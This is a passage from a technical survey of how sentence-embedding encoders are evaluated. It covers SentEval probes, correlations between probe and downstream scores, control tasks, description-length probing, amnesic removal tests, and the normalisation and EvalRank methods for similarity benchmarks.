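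Of the sentences that people had also judged, the untrained network labelled 83% as altered, although only 52% were. It therefore labelled at least 31% of them as altered when they were intact, so its accuracy on these sentences was at most 69%, below its score on the whole test set. Conneau and colleagues looked at examples and found no clear reason for the network's answers. They suggested that the architecture itself builds in assumptions that suit sentences well.

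A more ordinary candidate is padding, the empty positions that the original InferSent included in its max pooling. Suppose the largest value in one dimension across a five-word sentence is −0.3. Max pooling returns −0.3 if the sentence is processed alone, but in a batch with a seven-word sentence it returns 0, because the shorter sentence is padded with two positions of value 0. The embedding therefore depends on which other sentences are in the batch.

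Wieting and Kiela found that these zeros can reveal the label. SentEval sorts sentences by length before it forms batches, so most sentences share a batch with others of the same length and only some receive padding. In the film reviews, padding changed 23% of the embeddings, and 91% of those belonged to positive reviews. In the product reviews, it changed 59%, of which 82% were positive. Length itself was almost unrelated to the label. This could happen if SentEval also ordered sentences of equal length by label, because the positive reviews would then come last in each group and share a batch with longer sentences. With padding and sorted batches, an LSTM with random weights scored 84.0% on product reviews, compared with 78.7% without padding. Scores dropped when the sentences were in random order.

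Padding would affect max pooling but not an encoder that uses its last state, which matches the odd-man-out scores. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, which used max pooling without padding, scored at chance on that probe. Padding is the most plausible explanation, but it is untested. Wieting and Kiela measured the effect of padding on five downstream tasks but not on the probes, and Conneau and colleagues do not describe their padding. Running the untrained network on odd man out with and without padding would show whether padding is the cause, and it would take little compute.

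Until somebody does so, the claim that NLI training makes an LSTM worse than no training at all should carry little weight. A comparison between two trained encoders is more reliable. Three papers have tested both Skip-Thought and an encoder trained on NLI. In the third, *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, Perone, Silveira and Paula compared eleven encoders released by other groups.

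| Experiment | Probes on which Skip-Thought did better | Downstream tasks on which the NLI encoder did better |
|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Wieting and Kiela | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Perone and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 14 of 16 |

In all three experiments, which used different copies of both encoders, the NLI encoder usually scored higher than the other encoder on the downstream tasks but scored lower on most probes of grammar.

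### Which probes predict downstream scores

Conneau and colleagues also measured how probe scores correlate with downstream scores, computing Spearman's ρ for each pair of probe and downstream task across more than 40 encoders.

Word-content scores had a statistically significant positive correlation with scores on every downstream task. Sentence-length scores correlated negatively with most of them. Conneau and colleagues concluded that current downstream tasks don't require very abstract knowledge, since an encoder can do fairly well by preserving the words. They took the negative correlations as a sign that better encoders discard superficial information such as length. In their translation networks, the sentence-length score did fall as training went on.

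The probes that need the most understanding, odd man out and coordination inversion, had the next largest number of positive correlations. Odd man out correlated with SICK entailment but not with SICK relatedness, perhaps because entailment requires closer attention to meaning. But the possible padding effect makes the odd-man-out correlations hard to trust.

The other experiment gave nearly the opposite ranking. Eger and colleagues computed the same kind of correlation from the scores of Perone's eleven encoders. The correlation averaged 0.64 over all pairs of probe and task. Sentence length had the highest average correlation with the downstream tasks, at 0.83, and word content the lowest, at 0.04.

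The scores on film reviews show how this can happen. For n encoders, when no two have the same score, Spearman's ρ is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks. Among the eleven encoders, the squared rank differences between film reviews and word content add up to 196, so ρ = 1 − 1,176/1,320, or about 0.11. The transformer version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder accounts for 81 of the 196, because it comes second on film reviews and last on word content. Without that one encoder, ρ rises to 0.42.

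| Encoders | Film reviews and word content | Film reviews and sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Eight max-pooled LSTMs of Conneau and colleagues | 0.42 | −0.79 |
| Eleven encoders of Perone and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| The same eleven without the Universal Sentence Encoder (transformer) | 0.42 | not computed |

For sentence length, the correlation changes sign between the two groups, which contain very different encoders. Among the eight LSTMs, one trained to reproduce its input (99.1%) and one trained to produce parse trees (93.3%) have the highest length scores. They score only 68.3% and 65.2% on film reviews, compared with 78.2% for averaged word vectors. Among the eleven, the best length scores belong to two versions of ELMo, a language model whose context-dependent word vectors Perone and colleagues averaged. ELMo also had the best result on five of their nine classification tasks.

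Embedding size may explain part of the positive correlation. In Perone and colleagues' results, the five encoders with at least 3,072 dimensions all score above 84% on sentence length, and the six smaller ones all score below 80%. Eger and colleagues showed that larger embeddings also do better on downstream tasks with a simple classifier. Scores on the length probe could therefore rise with downstream scores even if no downstream task used sentence length.

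Eger and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion as Conneau and colleagues had, that downstream tasks seem to depend on superficial features of a sentence. But the two groups point to different features, and the best predictor in each study is the worst in the other. Eger and colleagues noted the contradiction and left open how far downstream tasks depend on the probed properties. Each group's correlations describe only the encoders it chose, and neither set is a random sample of possible encoders.

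Work on BERT-based encoders in 2025 found a different pattern. On tasks such as ordering sentences, judging sentiment and recognising entailment, plain averages of BERT's output vectors adapted better than embeddings from encoders with extensive further training, such as SBERT and SimCSE. In this work, grammatical and discourse properties were the stronger indicators of downstream results.

### Training tasks and small words

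The ten probes use sentences from books and mostly test broad grammatical facts. Kim and colleagues' nine probes are narrower, testing small grammatical words, and show more clearly how a training task shapes an encoder. They contain 3,544 sentences or sentence pairs labeled by human annotators. In four, the task is to judge whether a sentence sounds natural after a small change, such as "and" becoming "but", or whether a text has its sentence break in the right place. The other five are entailment problems whose answers depend on a word such as "not" or "without".

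Kim and colleagues tested a random version of their LSTM as well as seven trained ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the random network, the networks trained on the best and worst tasks, and individual human annotators.

| Probe | Untrained | Best training task | Worst training task | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words | 51 | Next-word prediction, 67 | Image captions, 52 | 86 |
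| "The" and "a" | 59 | Next-word prediction, 72 | Skip-Thought, 59 | 86 |
| Conjunctions | 53 | NLI, 68 | Image captions, 55 | 88 |
| Sentence breaks | 51 | Grammatical categories, 82 | Discourse markers, 59 | 82 |
| Prepositions | 46 | NLI, 50 | Image captions, 41 | 77 |
| Negation | 55 | NLI, 59 | Image captions, 49 | 80 |
| Spatial words | 54 | NLI, 62 | Image captions and Skip-Thought, 40 | 86 |
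| Quantities | 62 | NLI, 65 | Skip-Thought, 54 | 87 |
| Comparisons | 48 | Translation, 56 | Skip-Thought, 45 | 85 |

Each of four training tasks ranked first on at least one probe. On four probes (prepositions, negation, spatial words and quantities), the worst training task left the network at least five points below its untrained version. Runs with different random weights varied by only about one point. More training data did not by itself raise scores. The network that learned grammatical categories saw 38,000 sentences and averaged 60%, while Skip-Thought saw four million and averaged 54%, the same as the untrained network.

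Kim and colleagues give an example of what a training task can leave out. The word "below" can describe a position in space or a number, as in an income below some limit. A network trained on NLI and one trained to match captions to images each got 7 of 11 spatial uses right. On the six numerical uses, the NLI network got three right and the image network got none, as one would expect if it had learned the word from pictures. With so few examples, this is only an illustration.

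The NLI encoder had an advantage on the five entailment probes that was unrelated to its embeddings, because Kim and colleagues trained the classifier for those probes on MultiNLI, the same data the encoder had been trained on. It came first on four of the five. The classifier also compared the individual words of the two sentences, so these scores do not measure what one fixed-length vector holds. The single-sentence probes do pool the network's output into one vector, and the NLI encoder led on only one of those four.

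Even with all its weights fine-tuned to the task, BERT reached 97% on conjunctions but scored below the untrained LSTM on question words (50%) and articles (52%). Each of those probes has only about 400 training sentences, which may be too few for so large a network.

### Why use both kinds of test

A downstream score measures how well a classifier solves a task using an embedding, but it does not identify which properties of the sentence the classifier relied on. A probe tests whether a classifier can read one named property from the embedding, whether or not any task needs that property. So some encoders do well on downstream tasks and badly on probes, and others do the reverse.

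Of the eleven encoders that Perone and colleagues compared, the transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder scored highest on classifying question types (93.8%) and product reviews (86.0%). It scored lowest on word content, at 54.2%, while averaged GloVe vectors scored 88.7%. A user who wants to find sentences that mention a particular product could not detect this weakness from the classification scores.

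By contrast, the encoder trained to produce parse trees did well on these probes but poorly on most downstream tasks. With max pooling, it scored 95.1% on subject number and 89.6% on top constituents, above the estimated ceilings of 88.0% and 84.0%. Conneau and colleagues attribute such scores to its training, in which it learned to copy the same parser that supplied the probes' labels, errors included. On an STS benchmark, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.36, compared with 0.70 for averaged word vectors.

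Low probe scores need the same care as high ones. The network that learned to reproduce its input sentence scored 17.5% on word content, although it needs the words to reproduce the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suspect that its embedding stores the words in a form that their classifier cannot easily read. A low score therefore shows that a property is hard to extract with one kind of classifier. For a user with a simple classifier and little data, such a property may be no more useful than a missing one.

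Probes need a random baseline as much as downstream tasks do. InferSent scores 93.5% on word content, but a random projection of the same size scores 97.1%, so the high score can't be credited to training. On tense, InferSent scores 86.8%, 0.2 points above a random LSTM.

Skip-Thought was trained for a month, yet it averaged 0.4 points less than the best random encoders on SentEval's downstream tasks. It beat the best random encoder on two probing tasks, scoring 69.4% against 62.9% on bigram shift and 68.9% against 63.1% on coordination inversion. Its training did teach it something about the order of words and clauses, but the downstream scores barely reflected this.

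## Probes that find properties the task never needed

Researchers often take a high probe score for a property to mean that the encoder uses that property to do its task. For example, if a probe can tell the tense of the main verb from an NLI encoder's embeddings, tense seems to help the encoder recognise entailment. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training encoders on data where the property could not help with the task.

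### A property held constant

"Probing the Probing Paradigm" builds a control dataset from MultiNLI by keeping only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this dataset, it cannot help an encoder tell entailment from contradiction. The paper builds two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. The three contain 69,652, 102,452 and 43,178 training pairs, between 11% and 26% of MultiNLI's.

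Having less data could also change what an encoder learns, so for each control dataset Ravichander and colleagues drew an ordinary sample of MultiNLI of the same size. They trained four encoders on each set: one that sums word vectors, and three bidirectional LSTMs that respectively average their hidden states, take the maximum and use the last state. All four started from GloVe vectors and adjusted them during training. They then froze the encoders and trained a small neural network on each of three SentEval probes. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50%.

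| Encoder | Tense: ordinary / past only | Subject number: ordinary / singular only | Object number: ordinary / singular only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 82.36 / 82.20 | 76.55 / 75.69 | 75.49 / 74.38 |
| LSTM, average | 82.93 / 82.79 | 79.53 / 78.81 | 76.11 / 75.48 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.14 / 81.04 | 78.56 / 79.51 | 74.79 / 72.44 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.43 / 78.44 | 81.52 / 78.90 | 72.65 / 72.82 |

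The control data lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons, but only by 0.8 points on average and never by more than 2.7. Every encoder still beat guessing by more than 20 points. On past-tense NLI pairs, the averaging LSTM scored 65.1% when trained only on past-tense pairs and 63.5% after ordinary training, so never seeing another tense did not lower its accuracy.

The control datasets probably include some present-tense pairs by mistake, because the automatic procedure that sorted the sentences agrees with SentEval's tense labels only 89% of the time. But there is no obvious reason why the tense of these pairs would predict the entailment label.

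### Where the tense information came from

Most of the tense information that probes found in the encoders came from the word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues trained the same encoders on all of MultiNLI, once from GloVe vectors and once from random ones. Probing accuracy for tense was between 74.6% and 83.7% with GloVe, and between 60.1% and 63.0% with random vectors. The LSTMs' NLI accuracy fell by only six or seven points.

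Like SentEval's downstream scores, a probe score does not distinguish what the encoder learned in training from what its word vectors already contained.

The LSTMs with random word vectors instead of GloVe still scored above chance on tense, and again it hardly mattered whether tense could help with the task. They scored 61.1% to 63.9% after training on the ordinary sample and 61.5% to 63.1% after training on past-tense pairs. Words such as "was" and "did" may explain the above-chance scores. A random vector still identifies its word, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in past-tense sentences.

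### Finding the letter c

Natural sentences have too many overlapping cues for researchers to be certain that a property is irrelevant. So Ravichander and colleagues also made up a task with strings of up to 30 letters, using only a, b and c. Every string starts with a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. For example, "b" entails "bc" but not "acb".

In one version, a random half of the strings had a c inserted after the first letter. The c was unrelated to the label. An LSTM with 200 units learned the task with 100% accuracy. A probe given the embedding of a single string then predicted whether the string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy.

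In another version, both strings contained a c whenever the premise entailed the hypothesis, so c alone was enough to predict the answer. The probe scored 100% in that version, only about ten points higher than when the property was useless for the task.

LSTMs with fewer units solved the task equally well, but the probe found c less often in their embeddings. This suggests larger encoders have room to keep information they don't need. An LSTM updates its state at every letter, and nothing in this training penalises it for keeping a trace of a c.

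Ravichander and colleagues also tried to force the encoder to drop the letter c. They trained it together with an adversary, a second classifier trained to detect c while the encoder learned to prevent this. In the version with random c's, the adversary's accuracy ended up below 50%. But a new classifier, trained afterwards on the finished embeddings, detected c at least 94.5% of the time. If one classifier fails to find a property, that is therefore only weak evidence that the property is gone.

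### Why probes still matter for reused embeddings

Ravichander and colleagues criticized probes only as explanations of how a model does its own task. They accepted that if people reuse the embeddings for other tasks, a probe can show what information the embeddings contain, however that information got there.

SentEval simulates the reuse of a trained encoder on new tasks. A firm that wants to separate complaints about past events from complaints about current ones does not care whether NLI training required the encoder to represent tense. So the probe scores of the NLI, translation and Skip-Thought encoders are still useful for describing their embeddings, but they are weaker evidence about what each training task requires.

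An encoder trained on natural language inference (NLI) can solve that task perfectly and still carry information irrelevant to it, some of which may be useful for other tasks. A high NLI score therefore does not guarantee that the encoder captures a particular property, or suggest that it lacks a property NLI does not require.

When a probe detects a property, it may have learned that property in its own training, from embeddings that do little more than identify the words. Even if the embeddings do contain the property, the model may not use it. Researchers have proposed separate tests for these two problems.

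### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful classifier with enough data can learn almost any labelling from vectors that identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on from that word's vector.

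For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and relabelled the text accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the tag for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in every sentence. No encoder can have learned these tags from language, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

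They trained probes on vectors from ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe is marginally the most accurate on the real tags, but it does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the most common way of restricting probes, did not reliably make them more selective, while shrinking the hidden layer did.

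Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with tagging.

The method has a weakness, because the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with the first layer and 65.2% with the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions their assumption. Its probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

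Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes a property. That is a reasonable reading, but high selectivity does not show that the model uses the property. Memorising cannot explain the tense result in the control datasets, because no main verb appears in both the training and test sentences of the SentEval tense probe.

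### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard a property is to learn from the vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings of some sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if p = 1 and 1 if p = 0.5.

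Bob also needs the probe. In the version called online coding, he and Alice train it together as the labels arrive. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to send the next block, and they retrain it on everything sent so far. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

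where p_i is the probability given by the probe after training on the first i blocks.

For example, suppose 1,000 sentences are each in the past or the present tense. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 examples, the first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If a probe on another encoder's embeddings needs 500 examples to reach the same level and does no better than chance until then, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first has a shorter code length because tense is easier to learn from its encoder's embeddings.

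Voita and Titov also tried a second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two methods mostly agreed. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which contains only word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but online coding needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

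Measuring code length also helps distinguish trained layers from random baselines. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised the layers above them. On part-of-speech tagging, the first layer scored 97.8% when trained and 95.7% when random. The difference was much clearer in online code length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. But on coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, variational coding gave ELMo's trained second layer a slightly longer code than the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), although online coding favoured the trained layer.

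Code length measures how easily a probe can extract a property, not how much information the vectors contain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this distinction and warns that restricting a probe can hide information that is hard to extract. Code length suits users with a simple classifier and little data, for whom ease of extraction matters most. The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). A short code for tense would not show that the encoder needed tense for its own task.

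### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's vectors, then deleted the directions the classifier relied on. For instance, if the classifier uses only the first number of a two-number vector, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They repeated this until no linear classifier could beat always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words.

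As a control, the same number of random directions were deleted, because deleting directions can hurt performance whatever they contain. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The word accuracy is high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe | Most common label | Word prediction | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
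| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but removing the information about them did not hurt word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties in the experiment, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model was only 0.085.

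The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions to remove them, and deleting 738 random ones was almost as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three properties and adds two more precise removal methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, based on the average vector for each label. LEACE also deletes few directions, and it provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property. Each cell shows word-prediction accuracy after removing the property and after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

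| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the method gives no evidence that BERT uses them. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more harm, which supports the conclusion that part of speech matters for predicting words. However, the estimated effect of the 12 types falls from 32 points in the first study to between 4 and 7.

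Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data was unavailable. Excessive deletion is less of a concern for that test, since the original experiment removed at most 36 directions and did no harm. However, Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries, in which case the test was applied too late in the network to detect this.

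Removal tests are also limited because they delete only what a linear classifier can find, and they delete features that merely correlate with the property. They also test the model on only one task, which in these experiments was predicting words. To find out whether a SentEval task depends on tense, a researcher would have to remove tense from the sentence embeddings, retrain the task's classifier and compare the result with that of random removal.

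### Rankings that depend on the probe's settings

Probe scores depend on how the researcher sets up the probe, even when they are used only to describe embeddings. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) ran nine English probes on seven sentence encoders, including InferSent, averaged word vectors and a random LSTM. They used four types of classifier and six training sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, to check whether the encoders' relative scores stayed the same.

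The seven encoders' scores under logistic regression and a small neural network had an average correlation of 0.79. The average was only 0.20 between logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple classifier. The study counted correlations with a p-value above 0.2 as zero, so the small number of encoders may partly explain the lower average.

Training size also affected the results, which were least stable with 2,000 sentences and with 100,000, SentEval's default. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences agreed best with the other settings. Eger and colleagues warned against treating this "region of stability" as the truth, since settings can agree and still be wrong.

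One study probed encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian, using logistic regression and about 10,000 sentences. The English results mostly had little or no correlation with those in the other languages. The link between probes and downstream tasks also varied by language. Sentence-length probe scores correlated positively with downstream scores only in English, and the only negative correlation was in Georgian. The best overall predictor of downstream scores was a probe for subject-verb agreement, which SentEval does not include. It correlated positively in 7 of 12 combinations of language and task. Some of the training data was machine-translated, which may have affected the comparison.

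### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

A probe can respond to a property that its task does not require, and its accuracy will not reveal this even when the settings are fixed. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe outputs 1 or 1.5 for reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 for the others, so a cut-off between 0.5 and 1 separates them perfectly. Both probes detect praise for the service with perfect accuracy, but the second probe's output also depends on whether the review praises the food.

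Klein tested for this with two open language models of seven and nine billion weights, averaging their internal vectors over each text. The irrelevant attribute matched the target in 90% of the probes' training examples. He then used versions of the test texts in which only the irrelevant attribute had changed, and measured how far the probe's score moved as a share of the average gap between the two target classes. The ranges below are for probes on the smaller model that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

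| Target | Irrelevant attribute | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% |
| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 11–22% |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12% |

The probes' training data was the main cause. Reviewers write in the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet the probes picked up this attribute at least as strongly as negation, which does correlate with negative reviews. When Klein trained the probes on data without the artificial correlation, most of the effect disappeared, although some sensitivity to food remained. Choosing the probe that did best on texts where the two attributes did not match also reduced the problem, with little loss of accuracy.

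The edits are the weakest part of the experiment. Language models wrote most of them, and the two models that checked them agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. The effect was largest in the restaurant reviews, where people wrote the edits and labelled the results.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that estimate a language learner's proficiency from a text. The probes did well on new texts from the collections they were trained on but lost accuracy on other collections, apparently because they had learned cues about language and topic. Larger models seemed to represent proficiency better on the familiar collections. On the unfamiliar ones, the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer, so the probes could not show which model was best.

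SentEval's tense probe has the same weakness, because a classifier could score about 95% on it by detecting the most common tense in each sentence. Only the 480 or so test sentences where that method fails can show whether a classifier identifies the main verb, and SentEval does not report a separate score for them.

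## Similarity benchmarks and small changes of meaning

Probe and downstream scores depend partly on the classifier. Semantic textual similarity (STS) needs no classifier, but its scores depend heavily on how the researcher computes distance. Two encoders with nearly the same STS score can also differ greatly in how they treat a sentence and its negation.

### From human ratings to a score

For a pair of sentences with embeddings u and v, the predicted similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

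cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let c_i be the cosine for pair i, y_i the average human rating, and c̄ and ȳ the averages over all pairs. The Pearson correlation is then

r = Σ (c_i − c̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ (c_i − c̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)²).

Suppose three sentence pairs have similarity ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and cosines of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.94. The Pearson correlation is 0.97, although even the least similar pair has a cosine of 0.80. Spearman's ρ, which uses only the ranks, is 1. Neither number gives a cutoff between "same meaning" and "different meaning", which a program needs to merge duplicate questions.

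Eger and colleagues object to the use of both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation in these benchmarks. They argue that nobody has shown that cosine measures similarity of meaning better than other functions do. Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships, and a few extreme pairs can distort it.

### What normalization does to the ranking

To see how much the scores depend on the set-up, Eger and colleagues ran nine sentence encoders twice on a standard dataset, STS-Benchmark. For the second run they normalized the embeddings by subtracting each dimension's mean over all the sentences in the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation.

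Suppose the average embedding in a dataset is (10, 0). One pair of sentences has the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), and another has (10, 2) and (10, 5). Their cosines are 0.98 and 0.96, so the first pair looks slightly more similar. After subtracting the average, the first pair becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1, and the second becomes (0, 2) and (0, 5), with a cosine of 1. The large first coordinate that all the sentences shared had hidden the differences between them.

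The table shows the Pearson correlations for six of the nine encoders.

| Encoder | Raw vectors | Normalized vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe, 300 numbers | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Averaged Word2Vec, 300 numbers | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Averaged Word2Vec, 800 numbers | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| InferSent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sent2Vec | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Across all nine, the gap between the best and the worst fell from 29 points to 9. InferSent's lead over averaged GloVe vectors fell from 26 points to 5, and plain averages of longer Word2Vec vectors caught up with InferSent. Sent2Vec overtook the Universal Sentence Encoder. Results were similar with Spearman's ρ, where GloVe rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

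Normalization adds no information to the vectors. Anyone with the averages and standard deviations can reverse it, and a linear classifier could compensate for it by changing its weights and offset. GloVe's 21 extra points therefore come from vectors that suit the cosine better, not from any change in what they contain. Normalization also helped most encoders on downstream tasks, but usually by much less, which is consistent with this explanation. Eger and colleagues advise against scoring encoders with raw cosines. They prefer to learn the similarity function from training data, but would normalize first if cosines were necessary.

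### Similarity ratings as a gold standard

*Just Rank* also questions whether the human ratings are the right target. As with word similarity, the rating instructions did not specify whether related meanings, such as opposites, count as similar. In some STS datasets, a pair that shares some details should get a 2 and a pair that is only on the same topic should get a 1, but annotators can easily disagree about which applies. A common scale also requires people to compare unrelated pairs, which they find harder than comparing two candidates with one reference sentence.

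The paper also argues that researchers have tuned their methods to the test. Its main example is whitening, which spreads the vectors evenly in all directions. Whitening resembles Eger and colleagues' normalization but is more thorough. The table gives STS-Benchmark correlations (times 100) and accuracy on two sentiment tasks.

| Embedding | STS-Benchmark | Film sentiment (SST-2) | Film reviews (MR) |
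|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first output vector only | 20.3 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| BERT, average of output vectors | 47.3 | 85.2 | 80.1 |
| BERT, whitened | 71.8 | 80.2 | 78.0 |
| InferSent | 70.9 | 83.9 | 77.6 |

The embedding with the worst similarity score is the best on both sentiment tasks. Whitening raises BERT's similarity score by more than 24 points but lowers its accuracy on SST-2 by five. Most of the improvement comes from pairs that people rated between 0 and 2, so whitening mainly helps to rank pairs that have little to do with each other, which few applications need. The gain also disappears when Euclidean distance replaces cosine similarity, and the whitened encoder falls from third to last among five BERT-based encoders, behind the plain average it was supposed to improve.

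*Just Rank* proposes a replacement called EvalRank, which keeps only the pairs that people rated as most similar. It takes the top quarter of the pairs from STS-Benchmark and from STR, a newer dataset of relatedness ratings, and counts each pair in both directions, which makes 6,989 pairs. Every sentence from either dataset goes into a pool of about 25,000. For each pair, EvalRank sorts the whole pool by cosine with one sentence and records the position of its partner. Two scores summarize the positions:

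MRR = (1/m) Σ 1/rank_i,

Hits@k = the share of the m pairs with rank_i ≤ k.

If the partners of three sentences rank first, second and fourth, MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58, and Hits@1 is one third.

The paper then measured how well each test predicts accuracy on eight classification tasks, using 67 embedding models. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Downstream task | STS-Benchmark | STR | EvalRank (Hits@1) |
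|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.85 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.89 |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 0.21 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Film sentiment, two labels | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.83 |
| Film sentiment, five labels | 0.37 | −0.23 | 0.77 |
| Question type (TREC) | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.79 |

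When EvalRank was built from STR alone, its correlation with film-review accuracy was 0.85, while the usual similarity score on the same dataset gave −0.08, so better sentences do not explain the difference. The ratings seem to be useful for picking out close pairs but much less useful as a complete scale.

Two choices favour EvalRank in this comparison. Five of the eight tasks concern sentiment or opinion, so they tend to rank models alike. The paper also left out SentEval's paraphrase and entailment tasks because they resemble STS, and STS scores would probably have predicted those best. Such figures can also change with the set of models, as the conflicting probe correlations showed.

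Averaged word vectors also score close to encoders on EvalRank. Averaged GloVe vectors rank the right partner first 44.9% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the original InferSent and 52.3% for SimCSE, the best of the seven models compared. Highly rated partners often share words, and most other sentences in the pool are about something else, so matching words often finds the right partner.

### Pairs with almost the same words

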